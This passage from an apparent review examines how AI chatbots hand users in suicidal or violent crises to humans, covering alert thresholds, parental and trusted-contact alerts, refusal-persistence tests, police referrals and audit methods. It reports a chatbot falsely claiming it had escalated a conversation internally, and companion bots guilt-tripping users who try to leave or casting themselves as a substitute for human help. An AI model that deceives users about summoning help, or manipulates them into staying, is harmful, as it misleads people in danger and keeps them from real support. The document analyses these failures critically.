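These PPVs are very low. The calls can be worth the money even if fewer than one in 100 flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. CBT prevents more attempts but needs a higher PPV because it costs 11 times as much. Ross and colleagues point out that doctors accept similar odds in other decisions, such as prescribing blood thinners to heart patients with a yearly stroke risk of 0.6% to 2%.

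The results also show why a threshold should be set on the probability rather than on sensitivity. When the researchers halved the population's suicide risk, the required sensitivity for the calls doubled to 34%, but the required PPV stayed at about 0.8%.

A programme counted as cost-effective if it cost at most $150,000 per extra year of healthy life. At 95% specificity, three existing models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48%. All three met this standard for the calls, but only the model with 48% sensitivity met it for CBT. None would meet a stricter limit of $50,000, which would require a sensitivity of 57% for the calls.

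The weakest part of the analysis is its estimates of how much the help benefits patients. These came mostly from people who had gone to an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Nobody knew whether a patient who had come in about a sore knee and got an unexpected call about suicide would benefit as much. If the calls and therapy worked half as well, the required PPVs would double. The REACH VET results showed no clear effect on deaths, which is a reason to be cautious about the assumed benefit. The analysis also left out the cost of staff training and any distress or stigma from false alarms.

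A second example comes from England. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an economic study of OxMIS, a tool that estimates the risk of suicide in people with severe mental illness. Using the tool with a 1% threshold saved money and slightly improved health compared with usual care.

These results strengthen the case for using scores to decide who gets help that is gentle but too expensive to offer to everyone. Spittal and colleagues consider prediction algorithms too inaccurate for that, although the PPVs in their review, 6% to 17%, are far above the PPVs that Ross and colleagues require. But the figures from Ross and colleagues don't justify notifying relatives, because they leave out the harm of an unwanted notification.

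### Who chooses the weights

Even ordinary medicine has no agreed way to set a threshold. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states this and notes that the right level depends on how much weight individual doctors and patients give to the risks and benefits. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes an attempt to find doctors' thresholds by having them weigh the harms intuitively.

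The company that runs a chatbot usually sets its escalation threshold. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) explains part of the company's reasoning for a related feature, which alerts parents when a teenager searches Instagram for suicide or self-harm. Meta says it studied how people search, consulted its advisory group on suicide and self-harm, and chose a threshold of a few searches within a short time. It wanted to err on the side of caution without sending so many alerts that parents found them less useful.

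The company has the data to predict how many alerts a threshold will produce, but it also has an interest in avoiding lawsuits and keeping users. Clinicians know more about crises but may rarely meet the people whom a false alarm has upset. As a reasonable compromise, the company could publish the ratio of unneeded to needed actions it accepts for each step, such as five unneeded notifications for each needed one, so that patients, clinicians and regulators can debate it. At present, outsiders mostly have to infer the ratio from tests.

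Users could also set their own thresholds. In the prostate example, the patient's own threshold counts because he would suffer from either mistake. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the formula to account for how heavily a patient weighs the harm of treatment against the harm of the disease. If a user thinks an unneeded notification is twice as bad as the company assumes, the threshold rises from 17% to 29%, and if the user thinks it is half as bad, the threshold drops to 9%.

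OpenAI's Trusted Contact gives adults part of this choice. They decide whether anyone is contacted and who it is, but not how sure the company has to be first. Some people would accept a message to a sister when the company is 5% sure and others only at 50%, and a simple setting could allow for both. But people who are determined to die may choose the highest threshold or turn the feature off. A company could ask users to choose while they are well and delay any later change by a few days. That would protect some people from a decision made in a crisis, but it would also delay changes made for good reasons, such as a breakup with the person they had named.

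### Whether teenagers should have a lower threshold

Meta uses a low threshold for teenagers who talk to its chatbot. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (Meta, 2026) says that a person will review every flagged chat and that the company will alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta accepts that some of these alerts will be unnecessary.

OpenAI also alerts parents who have linked their account to their child's, but its threshold seems to be much higher. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media's testers set up more than a dozen new linked accounts and posed as teenagers in crisis for up to an hour at a time. They explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts that had been used to discuss such topics for weeks. Common Sense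 Media concludes that the alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

The most quoted result, two alerts in 450 prompts, is less informative than it looks because all the prompts came from a single account, and a parent doesn't need a separate alert for each one. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, but telling a parent is a much bigger step. The tests on new accounts are better evidence, though not conclusive. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts had not been linked that long. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it needs this time to avoid linking a child to the wrong adult. Other test accounts had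 been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

A teenager's history can reasonably count as evidence, because a real crisis is more likely after several worrying conversations. But an explicit first disclosure of a suicide plan should pass almost any threshold by itself. ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the psychiatrists thought were warranted. Those failures are harder to defend than the missing alerts, because an unnecessary referral does little harm.

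A low alert threshold suits most teenagers because B is probably larger for them than for adults. But C is also larger when a parent is the danger. One of Common Sense Media's fictional teenagers was a 14-year-old girl who had an abusive father and said that contacting him would put her in danger. The testers counted the lack of an alert as a failure in her case too, but alerting her father could have done more harm than sending no alert. Letting teenagers choose another adult to receive alerts, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would lower C for those most at risk from an alert and make a low threshold easier to justify for all teenagers.

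### Whether groups should share a threshold

If B and C are the same for everyone, the formula gives everyone the same threshold. That threshold treats people equally only if a given score indicates the same risk in each group. Psychiatric News (2021) reported that a study by Yates Coley and colleagues found that models for predicting suicide from health records may be less accurate for patients who are Black, American Indian or Alaska Native. One likely reason is that people with less access to health care have less complete records. Coley told MDedge that nobody can know whether a model will help or harm until someone evaluates it.

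A chatbot could have a similar problem with dialect, slang or a second language, even though it doesn't depend on health records. Suppose a score of 20% means a true risk of 20% for one group and 8% for another. With a notification threshold of 17%, the chatbot would send many alerts about the second group that the weights don't justify. If the scores understated the second group's risk instead, the chatbot would miss more cases.

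If the score is miscalibrated for some groups, a company can recalibrate it for each group and keep the threshold the same. To do this, the company must know or guess each user's ethnicity or first language, which many users would find more intrusive than the original error. It can at least check calibration across groups of volunteers who have given this information, and retrain the detector if it finds a large difference.

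Even with good calibration, a handover can do more harm to some users than to others. A police visit is more dangerous for someone from a heavily policed group, so C is higher and the formula gives a higher threshold. Applying the formula mechanically would leave more people from that group without help in an emergency. It would be better to make the handover safer, for example by sending a mental health team instead of the police where one exists, so that C falls and the same threshold can serve everyone.

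## What happens after a chatbot suggests or summons help

A handover succeeds only if the user and another person make contact. Most chatbot tests end earlier, when the chatbot mentions a helpline or a detector flags the conversation. The user may then refuse the suggestion or give up while on hold, and a relative may not see an alert until morning.

### After the user says no

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond when a user refuses outside help. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, 150 with each. The simulated user opened with one of 15 statements adapted from the Columbia scale (C-SSRS), ranging from a wish to be dead to an intent to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined and said they would rather keep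 talking to the chatbot, or that nobody else would understand. After up to ten refusals, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

The researchers counted how many refusals it took before each chatbot sent a reply that didn't recommend outside help. They defined a recommendation broadly, to include suggesting a friend or mentioning in passing that a crisis line exists.

Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply, nearly always with a specific resource such as a crisis line. All 17 chatbots would have scored close to perfect at referral on a test of first replies alone. But they differed widely once the refusals began. Gemini 3.7 Flash withstood an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 withstood 0.01. Eight of the chatbots gave up after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations.

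| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Replies to refusals that asked about barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 89% | 97% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 34% | 98% | 1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 8% | 80% | 12% |
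| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1% | 84% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

How persistently these chatbots repeat a referral is a poor guide to which one a person in danger should talk to. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral almost at once, but it asked about safety in every reply and brought up outside help again in three quarters of conversations after the user changed the subject. The scoring counts one reply without a referral as giving up, so it doesn't distinguish a chatbot that listens before trying again from one like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which almost never tried again.

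GPT-5.6 Luna did more of what a clinician might want than any other chatbot. It persisted through 8.17 refusals on average, kept asking about safety, and in 97% of its replies advised the user to keep away from anything they could use to cause harm. But like nearly all the others, it seldom asked why the user didn't want to talk to anyone.

### Asking what stands in the way

Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 173 (2.0%) asked about barriers to seeking it. Programmes that train ordinary people to help someone who is suicidal treat asking about barriers as a central skill. One of the best known, Question, Persuade, Refer, teaches people to raise the subject of suicide openly, persuade the person to accept help, and then connect them with it, but the chatbots mostly skipped the second step.

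The 2.0% mostly reflects the most persistent chatbots, because they sent the most replies of this kind. It may also make the chatbots look slightly worse than they were. Some of the scripted refusals already named a barrier, such as the belief that talking to someone else wouldn't fix anything, and a good reply could have addressed that barrier without asking a question.

Some evidence suggests that discussing what stops people from using crisis services makes them more likely to use one. In a 2019 trial, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock used software to identify people in crisis on Koko, an online peer-support service that Morris had co-founded. Some users received the usual list of crisis services. Others also had a short automated exchange about what might stop them from using those services, and they were 23% more likely to report having used one. The figure relies on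 self-reports in a follow-up survey, which many users will have ignored, but the exchange costs little to run and any chatbot could copy it.

### How persistent a chatbot should be

Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots were only modestly more persistent when the risk was more severe. They kept suggesting outside help through an average of 4.27 refusals when the user had disclosed an intent to act, compared with 3.01 when the user had disclosed a wish to be dead. Severity made more difference after the user changed the subject. Chatbots then made another referral in 68% of the conversations that had opened with intent, compared with 40% of those that had opened with a wish to be dead. In almost a third of the conversations in which a user had said they intended to kill themselves, the chatbot therefore made no further referral after the subject changed.

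In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot was less persistent than its predecessor. Average persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. In the two Claude pairs it started near zero, so it couldn't fall much. The study can't show why persistence fell. Developers may have responded to complaints that chatbots insert crisis numbers where they don't belong. If so, some of the decline could be an improvement for users who were never in danger.

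The script is the study's main weakness. Every simulated user refused in the same words and had no age, history or circumstances, whereas real people soften, explain themselves or change their minds. The researchers also used an API and gave the models no instructions, so the results may not match how the finished apps behave. A language model coded the content of the replies, and one person checked 100 of them. The persistence counts are more reliable, because two different models agreed 98.6% of the time on whether a reply contained a referral.

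Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that how persistent a chatbot should be is still an open question. Repeating the same phone number ten times could easily drive someone away, but stopping after one refusal is hard to defend if the user has said they will act today. It seems sensible for the chatbot to ask what put the user off and then offer something easier, such as texting a crisis line instead of calling, or sitting in the same room as a flatmate. It could return to the subject later in the conversation, and do so sooner if the danger is greater. No trial has compared these approaches among users in crisis.

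### From a phone number to a person

Even a user who doesn't refuse help may never make the call. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that most people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide don't call it, and that many patients discharged from emergency care after a suicidal crisis miss their follow-up appointments. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes towards seeking it but have not, on average, made people more likely to do so. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help, a pattern psychologists call help negation.

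AI companies could fairly easily count how many users tap the number on a helpline card. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a figure for ChatGPT. The count wouldn't show whether anyone answered, but it would give an upper limit on how many users reached a counsellor by tapping the number.

Human services try to close the gap with a warm handover, in which someone stays with the person until the next helper has made contact. In a 2018 study, Barbara Stanley and colleagues followed 1,640 suicidal patients seen in the emergency departments of nine American veterans' hospitals. At five of the hospitals, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient before discharge, then phoned them repeatedly until they had started treatment or no longer wanted the calls. Over six months, 3.0% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at the hospitals that gave usual care. Patients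 given the plan and calls were also about twice as likely to attend an outpatient mental health appointment. The researchers didn't randomise patients, and they can't separate the effect of the calls from that of the plan.

Callers to crisis lines also value follow-up calls. Gould and colleagues interviewed 550 people who had received such calls from American crisis centres, and about 80% said the calls had helped stop them from killing themselves. The interviewees had all agreed to both the calls and the interview, so the figure probably overstates the benefit.

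A chatbot can imitate some of this. For the student who won't be needing the conclusion, it could offer to help write a first text to a crisis line, stay in the conversation until a counsellor replies, and ask the next day how it went. Following up matters if the counsellor was slow or unhelpful, because the student may otherwise decide that seeking help is pointless. The chatbot would need permission to start that follow-up conversation, and a way to tell that a counsellor has replied.

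Chatbots have also claimed to summon someone when they hadn't. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which had convinced him over nearly a month that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" for OpenAI to review, and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical alert. Adler counts these among several false promises. Brooks was trying to file a complaint, but a user in danger who believed similar promises might wait for help that nobody had sent.

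### Trusted Contact, step by step

A notification avoids some of these problems because the user doesn't have to call anyone. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, is the most fully described scheme of this kind for adults. It has five steps, and the process can stop at any of them.

The user first has to choose a contact. OpenAI allows one per account and requires an email address for that person, but a phone number is optional. The feature works only on personal accounts, so a student who confides in ChatGPT through a university account cannot use it.

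Automated monitoring then has to flag the conversation. In its May announcement, OpenAI said the system looked for talk of self-harm that indicated a serious safety concern, but its current help page refers only to suicide. If the rule changed along with the wording, someone who injures themselves without wanting to die may no longer trigger an alert.

In the third step, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. OpenAI promises that without this warning, no reviewer will read the conversation for this purpose and the contact won't be notified. That promise may reassure people who would otherwise say less. The warning may also give someone who doesn't want help a chance to block it, because users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI's description doesn't rule out doing so before the notification is sent.

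Trained reviewers then decide whether to notify the contact. Their target is under one hour, but OpenAI hasn't said how often they meet it. Although an hour is quick for reviewing a private conversation, it is a long wait for someone in immediate danger.

Finally, OpenAI sends the contact an email, text, WhatsApp message or in-app notification. The message names the user, says that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and includes a request to check in. It also says that the system may have misread the conversation, and advises calling emergency services if the contact fears for the user's immediate safety. OpenAI reassures contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. But without a transcript, the contact can't tell whether the user plans to attempt suicide that night or the system misread a short story, and has to ask.

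The table shows how the losses add up, starting with the 1,500 people in a million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning. It assumes that the detector and reviewers are as accurate as in the earlier examples. The 1% enrolment is a guess. The last row assumes that contacts reach the user as often as Sona's clinicians did.

| Stage | People remaining, per million users |
|---|---|
| Show signs of suicidal planning | 1,500 |
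| Have a contact who accepted (1%) | 15 |
| Detector flags them (92%) | 14 |
| Reviewers approve the notification (90%) | 12 |
| Contact reaches them (42%) | 5 |

On these assumptions, a detector that missed nobody would help less than one additional person, while doubling enrolment would help five more. The last step could go better than assumed, because a relative may be easier to reach than a stranger's phone call suggests. But a company that wanted more of its users to get help would do well to make the feature easy to see. NPR's reporters found that OpenAI had not done this.

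### Alerts to parents

Parental alerts require less of the person in distress. Once a parent and teenager have linked their accounts, OpenAI alerts the parent to signs of serious danger without the teenager having to choose that parent to receive alerts. When OpenAI introduced these controls in September 2025, The Decoder reported that the company might also alert emergency services if necessary. That goes further than anything OpenAI has described for suicidal adults.

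In July 2026 OpenAI extended the alerts to cases in which it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). The company said the new alerts shouldn't apply to fiction, gaming or general anger. In August it added alerts for eating disorders.

The alerts rarely arrived when Common Sense Media tested them. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports four alerts across all its testing. Fowler works with the charity's Youth AI Safety Institute.

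The same tests compared ChatGPT's referrals before and after its teen mode launched in August 2026. On prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific kind of medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. But ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. That may be better advice for the many teenagers who would never call a hotline, but those without a trusted adult need the hotline too. The institute takes money from some of the companies it evaluates, though it says it keeps full control of its results.

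The scheme doesn't cover some teenagers. Testers who had registered as adults hinted over a week and about 1,000 prompts that they were younger, and eventually told ChatGPT that they were 13, but it never moved them into teen mode. Parents can receive alerts only from linked accounts, and a teenager who lies about their age to avoid restrictions is unlikely to link theirs.

Meta's lower threshold should produce more alerts, including more mistaken ones. Outsiders lack the figures to judge which company has the better balance. For ChatGPT, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists as unknown how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive, and how often the system fails to send one.

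OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation and 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. OpenAI could publish a count of its alerts to contacts and parents in the same way. It could also get a first estimate of how many alerts were right by asking each contact or parent a few days later whether they reached the person and whether the worry was justified.

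### When the threat is to someone else

Companies have been more willing to call the police when a user threatens another person than when a user threatens self-harm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes the rule OpenAI set out in 2025. ChatGPT would direct users who wanted to hurt themselves towards help. If a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, human reviewers would read the conversation and could report an imminent threat to the police.

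In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a user in Canada for possible violent activity. Reviewers judged that it contained no credible and imminent planning, so OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the user allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. OpenAI then discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban.

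About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the first account, and some wanted to alert the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Edelson, a law firm, represents the Raine family against OpenAI, so it has an interest in how people judge the company. Disagreement among reviewers isn't evidence that the decision was careless. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other equally alarming accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

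OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister after the shooting that an account can now meet the criteria even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under the new rule. She dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so the revision seems to have begun before the shooting, though the company promised further changes because of it. It also agreed to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and to review periodically the thresholds its automated systems use.

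OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company has over a billion weekly users, so that is roughly one referral for every five million. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it gave no figures for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country, and no count of arrests or of cases that came to nothing. The number of correct referrals is therefore unknown, as is the number of dangerous users the company missed. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to including those figures.

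In one case, a 25-year-old man in Florida began by telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages soon turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May 2026. Officers checked that the woman was safe and found she had saved many harassing messages from him. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today story. The police had evidence from the woman as well as the chats, so this was probably not a false alarm.

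Rijo describes a less settled case in Brazil, where a farmer was accused of telling ChatGPT over two months that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed OpenAI's report to the Brazilian government. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received only the farmer's side of the conversation.

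The Florida records also left out ChatGPT's replies. Without them, the police can't tell whether a user raised an idea himself or was responding to something the chatbot had proposed, perhaps as part of a story. OpenAI's reviewers presumably see the replies, but the people who decide whether to arrest someone should see them too.

For most suicidal adults, OpenAI still relies on referrals and Trusted Contact. A user who threatens a former partner may therefore get a police visit within days, while a user who describes an equally specific suicide plan may get only a phone number. This difference is defensible because an unwanted police visit can do harm. But it leaves few options between a phone number and a police visit for people who have named no contact, and the distinction is hard to apply when someone threatens both themselves and others.

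### Services with staff behind the software

Some services already have people ready to respond. Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, lets patients message their care team. In a 2023 study, Akshay Swaminathan and colleagues, several of whom worked for Cerebral, tested a system that picks out messages describing a crisis, defined as thoughts of suicide or homicide, domestic violence, or self-injury. It searches for key words, then uses a simple statistical model to select which messages to show a crisis specialist.

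The researchers ran the system on 102,471 messages in October 2022. It caught 98% of the crisis messages, and 66% of its alerts were correct. Specialists typically assessed a flagged message within 8 to 13 minutes of its arrival. Before the system existed, this took about nine hours.

This is a large gain from fairly simple software. A third of the alerts were mistaken, but a specialist only had to read one message to check each of them, so the company could tolerate the errors. The system also worked because patients had signed up for care, Cerebral knew who they were, and specialists were on duty. The study measured how quickly staff read a message, not how quickly they reached the patient or whether the patient was better off. Sona's clinicians responded about as fast and still reached fewer than half of the people who had triggered an alert.

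Staff may have a lot to do even when most patients are not in crisis, as a 2025 trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot shows. Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot and tested it themselves. Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use Therabot or to wait. They excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. Symptoms improved substantially more in the Therabot group, and fell by about half among those with depression.

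Staff monitored the conversations throughout. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot, such as medical advice. The treatment group had 106 people, so there was about one safety intervention for every seven participants. At the same rate, a company with 100,000 similar users would have to handle about 14,000 safety interventions over a comparable period.

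The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by clinical staff. Its results are a poor guide to how safe the chatbot would be alone, because staff may have prevented harm in some of those 28 cases. A company that cites the trial to support an unsupervised product is leaving out the supervision, which was part of the treatment. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary, since a research team has good reason to be careful with an untested chatbot.

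### Companions that present themselves as the support

Some chatbots suggest outside help but then encourage the user to rely on them instead. Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, with a strong correlation of −0.80 across 17 chatbots. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers to a user with suicidal thoughts. When the user said they would rather keep talking to it, it replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about the user's safety but no longer mentioned anyone else.

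This reply can be reasonable, because someone who has just turned down a helpline may be safer talking to the chatbot than left alone. It becomes a problem if the chatbot permanently takes the place of human help. A user who hears every night that the companion will always be there has less reason to turn to a person, and the companion can't notice that they have stopped eating or go to see them.

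The correlation doesn't establish a commercial motive. Some of the least persistent chatbots were open models that anyone can download, and the researchers used none of the companies' apps. The chatbots may have been complying with the user's stated wish. Nepal and colleagues also cite a survey suggesting that people's intention to seek help from chatbots for suicidal thoughts is largely unrelated to their intention to seek it from other people. If so, many users are not choosing between chatbots and people, though a companion's replies could still influence what they do next.

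The evidence of a commercial motive is stronger for dedicated companion apps, which tend to earn more when people stay longer. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School tested how six of these apps respond to a goodbye by having a language model play the user and try to leave 200 times on each. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as if the character were physically holding them back. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz.

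The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never did this. Guilt-tripping is therefore a choice by the developers, or at least something they can prevent, even in a warm chatbot.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults, who chatted with a companion and then said goodbye. The most effective replies increased users' activity after the goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and some replies made them more inclined to quit the app. A company that looked only at time spent could mistake this for success.

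These were ordinary goodbyes, and the participants were not in crisis. But a companion that makes a user feel guilty for logging off could easily do the same when the user is leaving to phone a sister or see a doctor. Developers could test for this by having simulated users say they are about to contact someone, and checking whether the companion encourages them to do so. Such a test would be particularly useful for companion apps, which the large tests of general models mostly leave out.

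General assistants show milder signs of the same problem. A Youth AI Safety Institute tester posing as a teenager told ChatGPT that her friends thought she talked to it too much. It answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The friends were offering the kind of contact that a handover is meant to create.

OpenAI says it encourages teenagers to take breaks. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which relays a Reuters story in Chinese, the company reported that nearly half of teenagers who saw a break reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes. Many conversations end that soon anyway, so this figure means little without a comparison group that saw no reminder. The company also reported that teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, but the fewer than 2% who used it for more than three hours at a stretch may include some of those who most need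 someone else to talk to.

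## How to validate handovers on real conversations and outcomes

To find out whether its handovers work in use, a company has to check what its system did in real conversations against a reference label, then learn what happened to the users. Most studies use clinicians' judgement as the label. Clinicians disagree often enough to limit what this comparison can prove, and even a unanimous panel can't tell from a conversation whether the user later came to harm.

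### Clinicians as the reference label

When psychiatrists and psychologists rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each rejected half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time.

Vowels and colleagues report that K-Bench's clinicians disagreed about severity in about a third of comparisons for suicide and a sixth for self-harm. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, particularly high and imminent risk. These differences are small on the scale, but they can determine whether someone needs an urgent appointment or an ambulance.

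Sword's psychologists agreed more on whether a conversation contained risk (chance-corrected agreement of 0.79) than on whether the chatbot had escalated properly (0.43). The measured accuracy also depends on how their labels are combined. When Areias and colleagues switched to majority labels, the share of flags for harm to others that counted as correct fell from 84% to 55%.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied why such disagreement occurs in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities. Real differences between responses explained only about 27% of the variation in their ratings. Some of their widest disagreements were over responses about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, and another cared most about whether the person would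 go on to seek help. The third wanted responses to fit the user's culture and state plainly that they came from an AI. This psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses the same low score for boundaries.

Averaging the three raters' standards would produce one that none of them holds, and adding more raters wouldn't resolve a disagreement about principle. But three raters are too few to show how common each view is.

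*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a study from the company Wondi AI, reports a more encouraging result. A psychiatrist graded the risk in 516 Reddit posts on a four-level scale based on the C-SSRS. Two colleagues independently regraded 20 of them using his written rules, and no two grades for a post were more than one level apart. Grading the risk in a text seems easier than judging a reply to it. But only the first psychiatrist graded the other 496 posts, and he also wrote the instructions for the models the study tested. A company would do well to have several clinicians label the risk first and judge the handover separately, and to publish its results under more than one rule for combining their labels.

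A chatbot can match clinicians' judgement and still predict outcomes poorly. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment*, recruited 1,818 patients. About 13% of those who answered a survey a month later had attempted suicide, and the clinicians' assessments alone had predicted attempts little better than chance. A chatbot that copied those clinicians perfectly would have done no better. Clinicians' judgement is still the best label available for whether someone is in immediate danger, because no later event can settle whether they were.

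### Three failures in 800

The Ash audit is one of the few studies to check safety responses in a large sample of real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 sessions from users who had agreed to share data for research. They ran an LLM judge four times on each session, and two psychologists then reviewed any session that the judge had flagged but Ash's live classifier had missed.

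| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the live classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but the user got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

Ash's conversational model gave crisis resources in all but three of the 80 cases the classifier missed. The study's headline failure rate of 0.38% is those three cases divided by the 800 flagged sessions. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, repeated the figure and called the data reassuring. But he also pointed out in *Chatbot Safety* that nobody knew what the judge had missed.

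The 800 sessions are those the judge flagged, and not all of them involved a user who needed help. The psychologists found no risk in 264 and did not review the 456 that the classifier had caught, so the number of true cases could be anywhere from 80 to 536. The failure rate among true cases is therefore between 0.6% and 3.8%. If the judge had raised another 800 false alarms, the headline rate would have halved without any user being safer.

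The same counts show that the classifier missed at least 15% of the true cases among the flagged sessions (80 of at most 536).

None of the three failures was clear-cut. One user made an ambiguous reference to self-injury as the session ended. Another promised to contact someone, but Ash gave no helpline number. In the third case, Ash calmed the user without offering resources, and the user later reported that the urge had passed. The audit counted all three as failures because it checked whether crisis resources appeared, which doesn't show whether the user was better off.

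Bentley and colleagues report that in 4.5% of comparisons, VERA-MH's judge gave a milder rating where a clinician had seen high potential for harm. That is a share of all comparisons, most of which may have involved no serious lapse, so the judge must have missed a larger share of the cases that clinicians rated as high potential for harm.

### What 600 random sessions can show

The blinded review of 600 random sessions was the right design because it included sessions the judge had not flagged, so it could find cases the judge had missed. The judge caught all six true cases, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

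Ash gave crisis resources in all six cases. Stamatis and colleagues found no failures in 600 sessions and conclude that the failure rate is probably below 0.5% of all sessions. That is correct but not very reassuring, because if about 1% of sessions contain risk, a system that failed in half of those sessions would also have an overall failure rate of only 0.5%.

They also estimate between 3 and 5.5 failures across all 20,000 sessions, after allowing for sessions the judge may have missed. This assumes that Ash handled the missed sessions just as well as the ones the judge found. But Ash and the judge are both language models reading the same text, so a session that confuses one may well confuse the other. Without that assumption, the random sample is consistent with up to about 100 failures.

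The judge and the clinicians could also miss the same high-risk users. Under its instructions, the judge should usually not flag a user who denies any intent, engages with therapy and seeks help, even if they have expressed a passive wish to die. Some people at high risk deny their intentions. If the clinicians made the same allowance, both would overlook those people and the measured sensitivity would still be perfect.

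The main results include the judge's false alarms but not the live system's, so they don't show how many of the 594 users without suicidal or self-harm content saw a crisis banner.

### How many sessions are enough

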